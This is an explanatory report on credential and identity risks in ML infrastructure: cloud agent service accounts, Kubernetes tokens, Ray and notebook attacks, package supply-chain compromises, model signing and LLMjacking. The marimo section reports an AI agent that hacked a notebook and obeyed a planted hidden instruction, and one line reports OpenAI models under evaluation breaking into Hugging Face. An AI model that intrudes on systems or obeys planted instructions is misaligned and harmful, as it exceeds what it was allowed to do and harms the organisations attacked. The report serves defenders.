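| Shared between agents | Yes | If the customer reuses it | No |
| Access to storage at the start | Reads every bucket in the project | Whatever the customer grants | None |
| A stolen token used on another machine | Works | Works | Fails, unless the customer has turned the protection off |

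Google's advice that customers supply their own service account works only if that account has a narrow role. Google Cloud says the account will probably need the Agent Platform User role, which it also recommends for people who use the agent service. Code running under the account may then be able to deploy a second agent, which would run as the default service agent unless the code specified otherwise. An intruder could use that second agent to regain access to the project's buckets. A custom role without permission to create or update agents would prevent this.

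The new identities also need some upkeep, because when a customer deletes an agent, its permissions stay in the access policy until somebody removes them. Google Cloud describes these leftover permissions as inactive. A replacement agent gets a new identifier even if it has the same name and code, so it does not inherit them. They are therefore mainly a nuisance, and less dangerous than a forgotten key that still works.

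Google has fixed a related weakness that an outsider could exploit without any permissions at the company. Its Python software stages a model's files in a bucket before importing the model. If the developer did not specify a bucket, an outsider who had already created one with the expected name could receive the files. An update that Google Cloud announced on 31 March 2026 made the software check who owns the bucket and add random characters to default bucket names.

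### Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning

AWS accepts the execution role that a caller names for a SageMaker job only if the caller has a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, to pass that role. An administrator can limit this permission to particular roles. If the delivery company used SageMaker, it could let the trainee pass a role that reads complaints but not one that reads payroll files.

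Google applies a similar check to customers' own accounts. Google Cloud tells developers to obtain the Service Account User role on a custom service account before deploying an agent under it. The default service agent does not require this role, so the check is missing when the customer has not chosen an identity.

Amazon's check is useless if the policy lets the trainee pass any role. The check also takes place when someone assigns the role to the job, so it does little against a person who can change code that already runs under a powerful role. The XM Cyber researchers took over an agent on Google's platform this way.

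In 2025, the cloud-security company Orca Security reported a weakness in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed machine-learning platform. The service kept the scripts that launch pipeline steps in an ordinary storage account. Someone who could write to that account could change a script, even without permission to start a job, and the service would then run it under the identity of the computing machine. If a default sign-on setting was active, the script could also act with the rights of the person who had created the machine.

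Microsoft replied that this was by design, because it considers access to the storage account equivalent to access to the machine. But it revised its documentation and changed the service to run a snapshot of the code, so later edits to the stored script no longer affect the job.

### Whether broad defaults are a flaw

Unit 42 calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design". Google and Microsoft disagree, and their position has some merit. Anyone who can run code on a platform has a great deal of power there, so an administrator should grant that permission with care. Google's service agents also can't access a customer's other projects by default, and the customer must grant access before the platform can read a bucket in a different project. A company that keeps its payroll files in one project and its experiments in another would have lost little through the agents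 described above.

There is also a practical argument for read access to every bucket. In one of the standard ways of deploying an agent, the platform has to fetch the agent's code from a bucket the customer chooses, which can't be known in advance. Access to all buckets ensures that the first attempt works. Removing it now could break agents that rely on it.

Google might have chosen the default for these reasons, but they don't show that agents need it. Google Cloud describes the default service agent's role as including the permissions "required for deployed agents", yet recommends an identity that starts without access to any bucket. Reading one bucket during deployment also requires much less access than reading every bucket for as long as the agent runs.

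The disagreement is about whether permission to run code should include permission to use the identity the code runs under. AWS gives administrators a separate control for each. Google's default combines them, so administrators depend on the documentation to find this out. A sentence in a role description is weak protection, because someone granting `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` has no particular reason to look up a service agent's role. Google's defence is therefore fair for customers who read the page and chose the default anyway, but much less fair for everyone else.

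The defence fails for the Ray cluster. Administrators give people the Viewer role so they can look without changing anything, and a root shell with write access to the project's data contradicts that purpose, however well it is documented.

XM Cyber, Palo Alto Networks and Orca sell products that look for excessive permissions, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Neither of the two firms that studied Google's platform reported that criminals had used these routes. But Google's own role description confirms the central finding about agents. Until the default changes, a company that uses the default should allow only people it would trust with every file in the project to create or update agents.

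## Credentials within reach of notebooks and shared clusters

A company that runs training jobs on its own cluster avoids a managed platform's service agents, but its jobs still need identities. Kubernetes assigns these automatically, so a job may receive one it doesn't need.

### The job's identity and the machine's

Suppose the delivery company moves its training to a Kubernetes cluster on rented cloud machines. Each job runs in a pod, a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together on one machine. Each pod belongs to a namespace, a section of the cluster that administrators can use to separate teams or projects.

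Every Kubernetes namespace has a service account named "default". According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a pod that doesn't specify another account uses this one. Kubernetes normally puts a token for the account in a file that any code in the container can read. The token authenticates the pod to the API server, the program through which people and software control the cluster. The account's permissions determine what the pod can do there. A job that only trains a complaints model gets a token even though it may never need to contact the API server.

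These Kubernetes tokens are bound to the pod, so they stop working about a minute after the pod's deletion takes effect. They are also bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it while it remains valid. The sample token in the guide is valid for 365 days. Deleting the pod would end it sooner, which helps with a training job that finishes overnight but not much with a notebook left running for months. Kubernetes versions before 1.22 automatically created long-term tokens, and an administrator can still create one that never expires.

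Each machine has its own identity, separate from those of its pods. A program called the kubelet starts the pods and uses the machine's identity to log in to the API server. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* lists what the kubelet may read, including the pods on its own machine and their Secrets (the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys). An intruder who breaks out of a notebook's container and takes over the machine can therefore get the Secrets of every other pod there, but not Secrets used only by pods on other machines. A rented machine often has a cloud identity too, and code in a container may be able to fetch that identity's credentials unless something blocks the metadata service.

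### Why creating a job can mean borrowing an identity

A pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so permission to create pods "implicitly grants the API access levels of any service account in that namespace", according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. If the payroll program shares a namespace with the training jobs, the trainee can submit a job that runs as the payroll program's account. The trainee can also have Kubernetes place the payroll Secrets in the job's container. By default, Kubernetes has no check like Amazon's `iam:PassRole` to stop the trainee from choosing that account.

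Some permissions that look harmless have similar effects. Anyone allowed to list Secrets can also read their contents, because the list includes those contents. The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` lets its holder run commands in every pod on a machine without leaving the usual audit record, although it sounds read-only. Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust.

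Machine-learning tools add to the problem by keeping credentials next to the code that users submit. A notebook server runs code for anyone who gets past its login, and its settings may include keys for the storage buckets, the model registry and the experiment tracker, which records training runs. A workflow scheduler, which starts the steps of a pipeline in order, may hold credentials for all of them. If it runs each step as a pod, it also needs permission to create pods, which lets it use any service account in the namespace.

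Ray clusters have the same problem, and they also run several users' jobs side by side. Ray's *Security* explains that Ray runs whatever code it receives and does not enforce isolation between jobs in a cluster. One data scientist's code may therefore be able to access the keys a colleague's job is using.

### ShadowRay

Until November 2025, open-source Ray did not check who was submitting code, so anyone who could connect to a cluster's dashboard could run a job on it. Ray's developers expected companies to keep outsiders away with firewalls and other network controls, but many clusters were open to the internet.

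MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. Oligo Security, which named the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many machines kept a history of typed commands, which could include production secrets.

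Oligo's researchers described a later wave by different attackers in November 2025. The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that they also took the password to a company's production database, which was in the settings of a Ray job and gave full administrator access. On other hijacked machines, the researchers saw cloud credentials in code, command lines and environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). Some machines could also use roles from Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The article shows that the attackers could reach these cloud credentials, but not that anyone used them.

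The article's most quoted figure is more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The article also calls the increase tenfold in one place, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks.

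#### The dispute over authentication

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, had known about the problem since at least 2023, when its *Update on Ray CVEs* reported that it had fixed four of five reported flaws but treated the missing authentication as a design decision. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still labels the flaw "Disputed", and its *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* records Anyscale's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

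Anyscale has a point, since Ray exists to run submitted code and a firewall would have stopped strangers from submitting any. But that doesn't explain why Ray couldn't also require a credential. Treating the behaviour as intended also meant that a company that installed every update was still exposed if its network settings were wrong.

A separate flaw showed that even a private network may not protect Ray, because a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the developer's own computer. Ray 2.52 fixed this in November 2025, and on 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers exploit. In response, Saglam (2026) advised Ray users in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* to draw the network boundary as tightly as possible, because every machine inside it is in effect allowed to submit work.

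#### What Ray has added

Ray 2.52 also introduced token authentication, which Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called a missing layer in Ray's security. It was initially off by default, and a second entry in the vulnerability database listed that default as a vulnerability. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, reviewers rejected the entry because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the existing entry.

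Ray turns authentication on by default for local clusters starting in version 2.59 and for all clusters starting in version 2.61. From 2.61, the command that starts a cluster's main machine fails if no token exists, unless the owner has explicitly disabled authentication.

Ray's token authentication should stop the kind of attack that ShadowRay relied on, but it does little to limit someone who already has the token. All of a cluster's machines and users share one token, which never expires and is stored unencrypted in a file by default. Ray also sends the token unencrypted unless the cluster's owner protects the connection. Since version 2.55, companies that run Ray on Kubernetes can have it check access against Kubernetes permissions instead. Neither method isolates running jobs from each other.

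### The marimo attacks of May 2026

Marimo is an open-source Python notebook. Older versions had a flaw that let outsiders open a command line on the notebook's server without logging in. Sysdig recorded an attack through this flaw on 29 May 2026. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) attributes the attack to an AI agent working without a human at the keyboard.

The notebook's container had access to two things it should not have had. One was the control channel for Docker, the software that started containers on the host. Anyone who can use that channel can start a container with full control of the host. The attacker did this and obtained the host's password hashes (scrambled versions of users' passwords) and a private key for remote login.

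The other was the pod's service-account token. The account could list and read Secrets, so the token also exposed database credentials, AWS keys, an OpenAI API key, login keys for other machines and the address for posting to a Slack channel.

| Identity or credential | Where the attacker found it | What made it accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Pod's service account | Token file in the container | Kubernetes had placed a token there |
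| User account on the host | Private key on the host's disk | The container could control Docker |
| Database, AWS, OpenAI and Slack credentials | Secrets in the pod's namespace | The service account could list and read them |

Clark writes that the attacker obtained the cluster's entire store of Secrets, but the requests in the article cover only one namespace. The notebook may also have been a decoy with fake credentials, because one of the server's responses contained a planted, hidden instruction, which is unlikely in an ordinary company's notebook. The main evidence that the attacker was an AI is that it followed this instruction, which a human would probably have ignored. The attack is still good evidence of what an intruder will try, but not of how many real notebooks have such settings.

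Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an attack on another marimo notebook on 10 May that did not involve the cluster's identities. The attacker found two cloud credentials on the notebook's host and used them to retrieve a login key from Amazon's secret store. They then used that key to log in to a server and copied an internal database from it in less than two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, although the article's own timeline runs to about 69 minutes. Either way, a company that reviews its alerts once a day would have been too late to stop it.

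### Evidence that isolation can work

A platform can run strangers' code on Kubernetes without exposing these identities. Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope all run such code, and Gu and colleagues tested how well each hub separates one app from another. They deployed a private app that ran any command they typed, then looked for exposed service-account tokens, failures of network isolation and unsafe access to the host's files. They found none on any of the three hubs.

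The hubs were weaker at separating users within an app. Different users' requests could share a container, and the hubs did not automatically delete temporary files between sessions, so a malicious user might affect the next one. Replicate had also once weakened the isolation between apps by mistakenly putting several on a shared network.

The good result may not carry over to company clusters, because the hubs expect hostile code and have a strong reason to contain it. A company that lets only its own staff submit jobs can easily overlook the risk of hostile code. The test also covered only apps, not the rest of the hubs' infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and credentials in its dataset-processing infrastructure widened the breach, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went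 rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

### Settings that close these paths

The simplest change is to stop giving tokens to pods that don't need them. An administrator can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on a service account, or a user can set it on a single pod. The pod's setting takes precedence, so the trainee could turn the token back on when submitting a job. The setting therefore protects against an intruder who breaks into a running notebook, but not against someone who can create pods. To limit what pod creators can reach, the company needs a separate namespace for experiments, containing no Secrets or service accounts that they shouldn't have.

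A pod that needs a token should run as its own service account, without permission to read or list Secrets. In the 29 May attack, this would have prevented the attacker from using the token to read the Secrets, but the attacker would still have controlled the host. Clark therefore recommends never giving an application container access to Docker's control channel as well. Administrators can block privileged pods by enforcing either the Baseline or the Restricted standard, both of which come with Kubernetes. They should also limit who can edit a namespace's labels, because changing those labels can relax the rules.

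The company can protect the machine's cloud identity with a network rule that stops pods from connecting to the metadata service. A pod that shares the host's network may get around the rule, which is another reason to block privileged pods. Jobs that need cloud access should have their own identities with narrow permissions. GoLinuxCloud's *Protect Kubernetes Node Metadata and Kubelet Endpoints* also recommends testing whether the kubelet responds on port 10255, where older clusters gave out information without a login.

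A company that uses Ray should turn on token authentication and keep the dashboard off the public internet. It should run untrusted code in a separate Ray cluster, because Ray doesn't isolate that code from other jobs. If both clusters share Kubernetes machines, an intruder who takes over a machine could still reach the Secrets of every pod on it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends keeping pods with powerful service accounts off machines that run untrusted or public pods. A separate Kubernetes cluster would isolate them more completely.

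## Stolen rights to publish packages and models

The delivery company's build server needs almost no access to data, but the key file it uses to upload models is still worth stealing. If the release program deploys each new version that appears in the registry, a thief with the key could choose what the company's live systems run, and nobody can check a file of model weights by reading it.

An attack can reach many more machines when the compromised project publishes software for everyone. Most machine-learning code depends on libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store. The usual installer, pip, fetches the newest version of a library unless the developer has asked for a particular one. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular library can therefore run code on thousands of machines within an hour or so, and many of those machines hold publishing credentials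 of their own. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which attackers use the credentials they collect to compromise more packages. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) lists six cases of malicious releases on PyPI since December 2024, five of them between March and May 2026.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a library for running YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. ReversingLabs put its downloads at about 60 million. In early December 2024, four releases of the library contained software that mined cryptocurrency.

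The attacker first exploited the project's automated release job, or workflow, which GitHub runs on its own machines when a particular event occurs. Another Ultralytics workflow responded to pull requests, which are changes anyone can propose, by running the proposed code with the project's privileges. The attacker used it to plant files in a cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. The release workflow then restored the cache, built a package from it and published it as version 8.3.41. According to Nesbitt, the project had fixed one of these flaws in August 2024, then reintroduced it ten days after publishing the advisory.

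The maintainers struggled to find the cause because their source code was clean. The miner was in the files on PyPI but not in the public repository, according to their advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *PYSEC-2024-154*. Version 8.3.42, meant as the safe replacement, contained the same miner. Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, then wrote that there seemed to be "malicious code injection in the pypi deployment workflow itself", as TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports. A clean version followed on 5 December.

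Two days later the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without using the workflow. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had used an unrevoked API token that the workflow could still read. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a short-lived token from the release job instead of a stored key. PyPI's records show that the workflow published the first two versions, although Nesbitt says those were uploaded with a stored token too.

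The malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours, according to the security company HiddenLayer. The miner started when a program created a YOLO model, so the attacker could use the victim's computer. Computers that run this library often have expensive graphics processors.

Jocher stopped automatic releases while the team investigated. In version 8.3.48, Ultralytics split publishing into separate stages for checking, building, uploading and notifying, which limits the permissions each stage needs. It also stopped installing Python packages from a cache in the publishing workflow.

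### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. A machine that runs it is likely to hold keys for several model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The attackers who targeted LiteLLM used a long-lived PyPI credential from the project's build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blame three decisions (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the build shared one environment, the credentials for publishing packages and container images were stored there as fixed values, and the build fetched Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying a version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the shared environment let it read credentials that only the release step needed. The attackers then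 uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

#### How long the bad versions were available

Three accounts disagree on how long the LiteLLM malware was available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI did the quarantining and published the intervals. On its timeline, nobody had reported the malware by 11:25. FutureSearch counted downloads only within its 46 minutes, which would explain much of the difference between the download totals.

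A team checking whether it was affected might ignore an installation at noon if it trusted the shorter figure. In its notice, LiteLLM is more cautious than its headline figure suggests, and advises users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. A developer could therefore have installed the malware without knowing that their program depended on LiteLLM. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe, because its build specified exact versions.

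#### What the malware collected

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, remote-login keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, and pip runs on Python, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft.

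Some of the stolen material surfaced in August. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), the security firm CloudSEK had obtained data built from about 434,000 captured files and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. The number of organisations measures possible exposure, not victims. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* attributes to CloudSEK an estimate of 434,000 exposed build pipelines, but this appears to be the number of files. The same article reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were dumps from build machines. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the attack.

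#### What the maintainers changed

LiteLLM's team replaced its publishing credentials, pinned the GitHub components in its build to fixed versions and paused releases. It brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and compared earlier releases with the source code. Version 1.83.0, announced on 30 March, came from a new pipeline with isolated environments and a separate release process. According to PyPI, the project has since adopted trusted publishing. It also now signs its container images.

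FutureSearch overstates the case when it argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. Trusted publishing would have replaced the stored PyPI key with a short-lived token, so the attackers would have had to act during a release instead of whenever they liked. But if the scanner had still shared an environment with the release step, the malicious code might have taken that token. Separating the scanner from the release step was at least as important as replacing the key.

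### The Hugging Face conversion bot

A credential can also let its holder influence other people's models. Hugging Face ran a service that converted models from a pickle-based format, which can contain hidden code, to Safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers. Users could enter the name of any public repository, including ones they didn't own. The service then loaded the model, converted it and sent the result to the owner as a pull request from an official account, SFconvertbot.

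In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that attackers could use the conversion service against its users. The researchers submitted a model containing test code, which the service ran when it loaded the file. The code could read the token of the service's bot from an environment variable, and the container could contact outside servers. The researchers did not take the token.

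Anyone who stole the bot's credential could have proposed changes to every public repository on Hugging Face in the bot's name. Repository owners would still have had to accept the changes, but many routinely accepted the bot's proposals. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, including some accepted by Google and Microsoft. One Google model had nearly 3.84 million downloads in the previous month. The bot's pull request was the only one that model's owners had ever accepted, and they had rejected a proposed edit to its description. Reviewers can't check new weights by reading them, as they can a description, so they have to judge them largely by who sent them.

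The researchers also built an imitation of the service and found that code from one visit could remain active during the next. On the real service, an attacker might have been able to alter each model as it was converted, or collect the tokens of people converting private models. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, did not try this on the real service and reported no sign of tampering in the Google model.

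Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors library, had already listed the conversion tool as open to arbitrary code execution through this loading step. On a researcher's laptop, the flaw endangers that laptop, but Hugging Face ran the tool where it could reach a token with access to the whole site. A safer design would convert models in a container that holds no credentials, then pass the converted files to a separate program that opens the pull request.

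### How signing and provenance work

A signature lets someone who downloads a model check who signed it and whether the files have changed since. Suppose the delivery company wants its release program to deploy only models from its own training workflow. Signing would take four steps.

The signing workflow begins by computing a hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (an industry group), lists these files and their hashes in a manifest. One signature then covers the whole manifest, as NVIDIA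 explains, and leaves the model files unchanged.

Next, the workflow signs the manifest. Signing requires a private key, and a permanent one would be another secret to steal. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets the workflow use a temporary key instead. The workflow creates the key and presents a signed statement that identifies the workflow and its repository. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the statement and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that identity. The workflow can discard the key after signing. The same standard also allows companies to use their own certificates or key pairs.

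Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The company can use the log to spot signatures it didn't expect, and investigators can later work out which job made them. In the Ultralytics case, PyPI's staff could see from the log that the first two bad versions had come through the project's own workflow, so they could concentrate on the source code and the build.

Before loading the model, the release program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate. It must also check that the signer is the expected one, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name. The tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to specify the expected identity and the provider that vouches for it. For pickle files, checking after loading may be too late.

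#### Provenance

Provenance is a record of how a file was made. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of that record, including details such as the source repository and the system that built the file. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines what the record should contain and how well a build system must protect it. In Sigstore's *model-transparency* project, model signing is meant to prevent tampering after publication, while SLSA is meant to prevent tampering during the build.

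PyPI introduced attestations for packages in November 2024. According to PyPI (2024), an attestation links a file to the repository, workflow and exact source version that produced it. PyPI rejects any attestation it can't verify at upload.

#### Adoption

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 of the model-signing software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. By July, two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them on NGC. This protects the download, but a model altered before signing would still carry a valid signature.

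When attestations launched on PyPI, just over 5% of its 360 most-downloaded projects published them, according to Sigstore. Projects that combine trusted publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool produce attestations automatically, so the growth of trusted publishing roughly indicates how far attestations have spread since. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025 and that it accounted for more than 20% of the year's uploads.

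Nesbitt's scan from May 2026 is less encouraging. Of about 56,000 repositories that used the standard upload tool, only about 22% had moved to trusted publishing, and some 44,000 still stored a PyPI token. PyPI's count is compatible with this because it covered projects on all supported platforms, not only public GitHub repositories. Many tokens of the kind LiteLLM lost can therefore still be stolen.

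Publishing attestations also achieves little if nobody checks them. *PEP 740*, Python's standard for attestations, makes no recommendation on whether projects must provide them or installers should verify them.

### When a bad release has a valid signature

PyPI rejected Ultralytics' claim that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing (Gooding, 2024), and PyPI was right. The first two malicious packages came from the Ultralytics release workflow, as their genuine attestations recorded, but the attestations could not show that the workflow had used poisoned files.

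On 11 May 2026, the same kind of attack hit TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, on a larger scale. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They too had run code through a pull request and poisoned a cache. When the release workflow restored the cache, their code took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) calls the resulting attestations "indistinguishable from the real thing". The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

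| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | What a provenance check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Through the project's release workflow | A valid attestation |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | With an old PyPI token | No attestation, although the project normally had them |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | With a stolen PyPI token | No attestation, and no reason yet to expect one |
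| TanStack, 84 versions | With a token from the release job's memory | A valid attestation |

Provenance checks would therefore have stopped only the second pair of Ultralytics releases, and only for users who required an attestation. They would now work against the attackers who targeted LiteLLM, because its users can expect releases to come from a known workflow. Stopping attackers who control the workflow itself requires a different defence.

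#### Isolating the build

SLSA grades build systems. It says npm, the registry where TanStack publishes, reaches only Build Level 2 with its built-in provenance, although some press reports said TanStack's packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build system that signs its provenance records. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot poison another's cache or change its environment, and that the code being built cannot reach the signing key. A system that met those requirements would have blocked this attack.

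That is a fair defence of the framework, but it may not reassure developers who saw a valid signature and assumed that somebody had checked these things. Level 3 has limits too. To reach it on GitHub, developers currently call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolating the build system also doesn't prevent it from building malicious source code.

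A project can get some of the benefit without changing systems. Nesbitt recommends building the package in one job and uploading it from another that does almost nothing else, and not restoring caches in either. If only the upload job avoids caches, a poisoned cache can still corrupt the build, and the upload job will then sign a bad package.

#### Checking the source, the approval and the result

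SLSA also has a Source Track, which records whether a change was reviewed and who took part. It helps against an attacker who adds malicious code to the repository, but would not have helped Ultralytics, whose repository had none. PyPI recommends that a person approve each release. This stops unplanned releases, such as one started by an intruder. It is weaker against a poisoned cache, because the release and its source code look normal to the reviewer.

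Alerts can catch careless attackers. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malware failed, because a test found a problem after the stolen token was already in use. A failed run should not publish anything, so SLSA suggests an alert whenever one does. An attacker who let the tests pass would not trigger this alert.

A more thorough test is for an independent party to rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines and compare the results. A clean rebuild of the Ultralytics package would have lacked the miner. The comparison works only if the same source reliably produces the same file. Many packages meet this condition, but model training usually doesn't, and training a large model twice is expensive. Converting a model is much easier to repeat. An owner who received a pull request from SFconvertbot could have converted the original in an isolated container and compared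 the numbers. The delivery company can also record a model's hashes as soon as training finishes and compare them at each later stage. This would expose a model swapped on the way to the registry, but not one that went wrong during training.

#### What users can do

Users can protect themselves without waiting for maintainers to act. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every library a program uses, so a new malicious release doesn't enter the program until someone updates the file. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all the malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases.

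Cooldowns need exceptions for urgent security fixes, and Ultralytics' infected version 8.3.42 was supposed to be such a fix. Cooldowns also depend on somebody noticing the malware during the wait. In LiteLLM 1.82.8, a bug made the malware start copies of itself until they overwhelmed the victim's machine, and FutureSearch credits that bug with making the attack visible. Malware without such a bug might well go unnoticed for more than three days.

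## Stolen keys used to run models at the owner's expense

Malware like the infected LiteLLM versions collects keys for model providers, and a thief can make money from a stolen key without opening any of the owner's files. Whoever holds the key can run expensive language models, and the provider charges the owner. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a name Sysdig links to cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

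Suppose the delivery company also pays for a commercial language model that drafts replies to complaints. Its website calls the model with an API key that works only for that purpose. A thief who copies the key can't reach the complaints or the payroll files, but can send the model as many requests as the provider will accept. Providers typically charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a credential. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use and bill for usage later, so the owner may not notice the theft until the charges are very large.

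### From a stolen key to a subscription

Thieves collect keys from public code, container images and web pages, and they also search servers for files that developers have left readable. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes one such search of decoy servers holding fake AWS credentials, which triggered an alert whenever someone used them. Over six days, machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of the credentials. The thief's script requested files whose names suggested AI keys and posed as AI companies' web crawlers. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried the credentials on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers, and chose the cheapest model available.

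Thieves test stolen keys because a working key may not give access to any model worth selling. A cheap model is enough for the test. According to research by the monitoring company Datadog, summarised by O RLY CYBER (2026), the thieves' tools confirm that a key is live, list the models it can call in different regions, and then send a prompt capped at four tokens, which costs almost nothing. Some tools also look up the account's credits to estimate how much a buyer could spend.

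If a stolen credential belongs to a cloud account with broad permissions, the thief may be able to switch on language models that the owner has never used, and the owner can be billed for them. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the victims in several incidents that Google investigated had not activated the language-model services before the attack.

Resellers can't rely on a single stolen key, because the owner may cancel it at any time. They therefore put many keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards each customer request with a stolen key. Customers log in with credentials that the reseller issues and never see the stolen keys. When an owner cancels a key, the proxy can switch to another. Google calls these services "LLM mixers", and Unit 42 calls them transfer stations. Unit 42 found that many of them run on the same few open-source programs,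 which also handle billing and convert customers' requests into a standard form. In some of its cases, attackers added an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes.

Many transfer stations advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Unit 42 attributes the demand to high prices and providers' regional restrictions, and says many customers are developers who want cheaper access. It describes the trade as a grey market, so a low price doesn't prove theft. But a reseller can't buy access at full price and sell it at a discount for long, and many turn to stolen keys. The operator can also send buyers' prompts to a weaker model than they paid for, or search the prompts for sensitive data.

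A key may have been stolen even if its owner sees no charges in the days after a leak. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University left working keys in 300 decoy container images. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after the researchers published it. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, until someone spent the balance in less than 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves check such keys and hold them until a buyer is ready. Every AI key that thieves drained had unrestricted permissions.

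### How the trade grew

Most of this method already existed in May 2024, when Sysdig described the first case. According to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, the attackers got in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and searched for AWS credentials. They used a script that could check keys for Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI, among others. According to *Unveiling the LLMjacking Scheme*, they also had a proxy that let customers use the compromised accounts without seeing the credentials. The attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

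Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost at more than $100,000 a day for an advanced model such as Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig's daily figures are for what an attacker could spend in one account, rather than typical losses. Attackers had begun enabling models themselves instead of relying on those the owner already used. Sysdig also recorded a tenfold rise in requests during July 2024.

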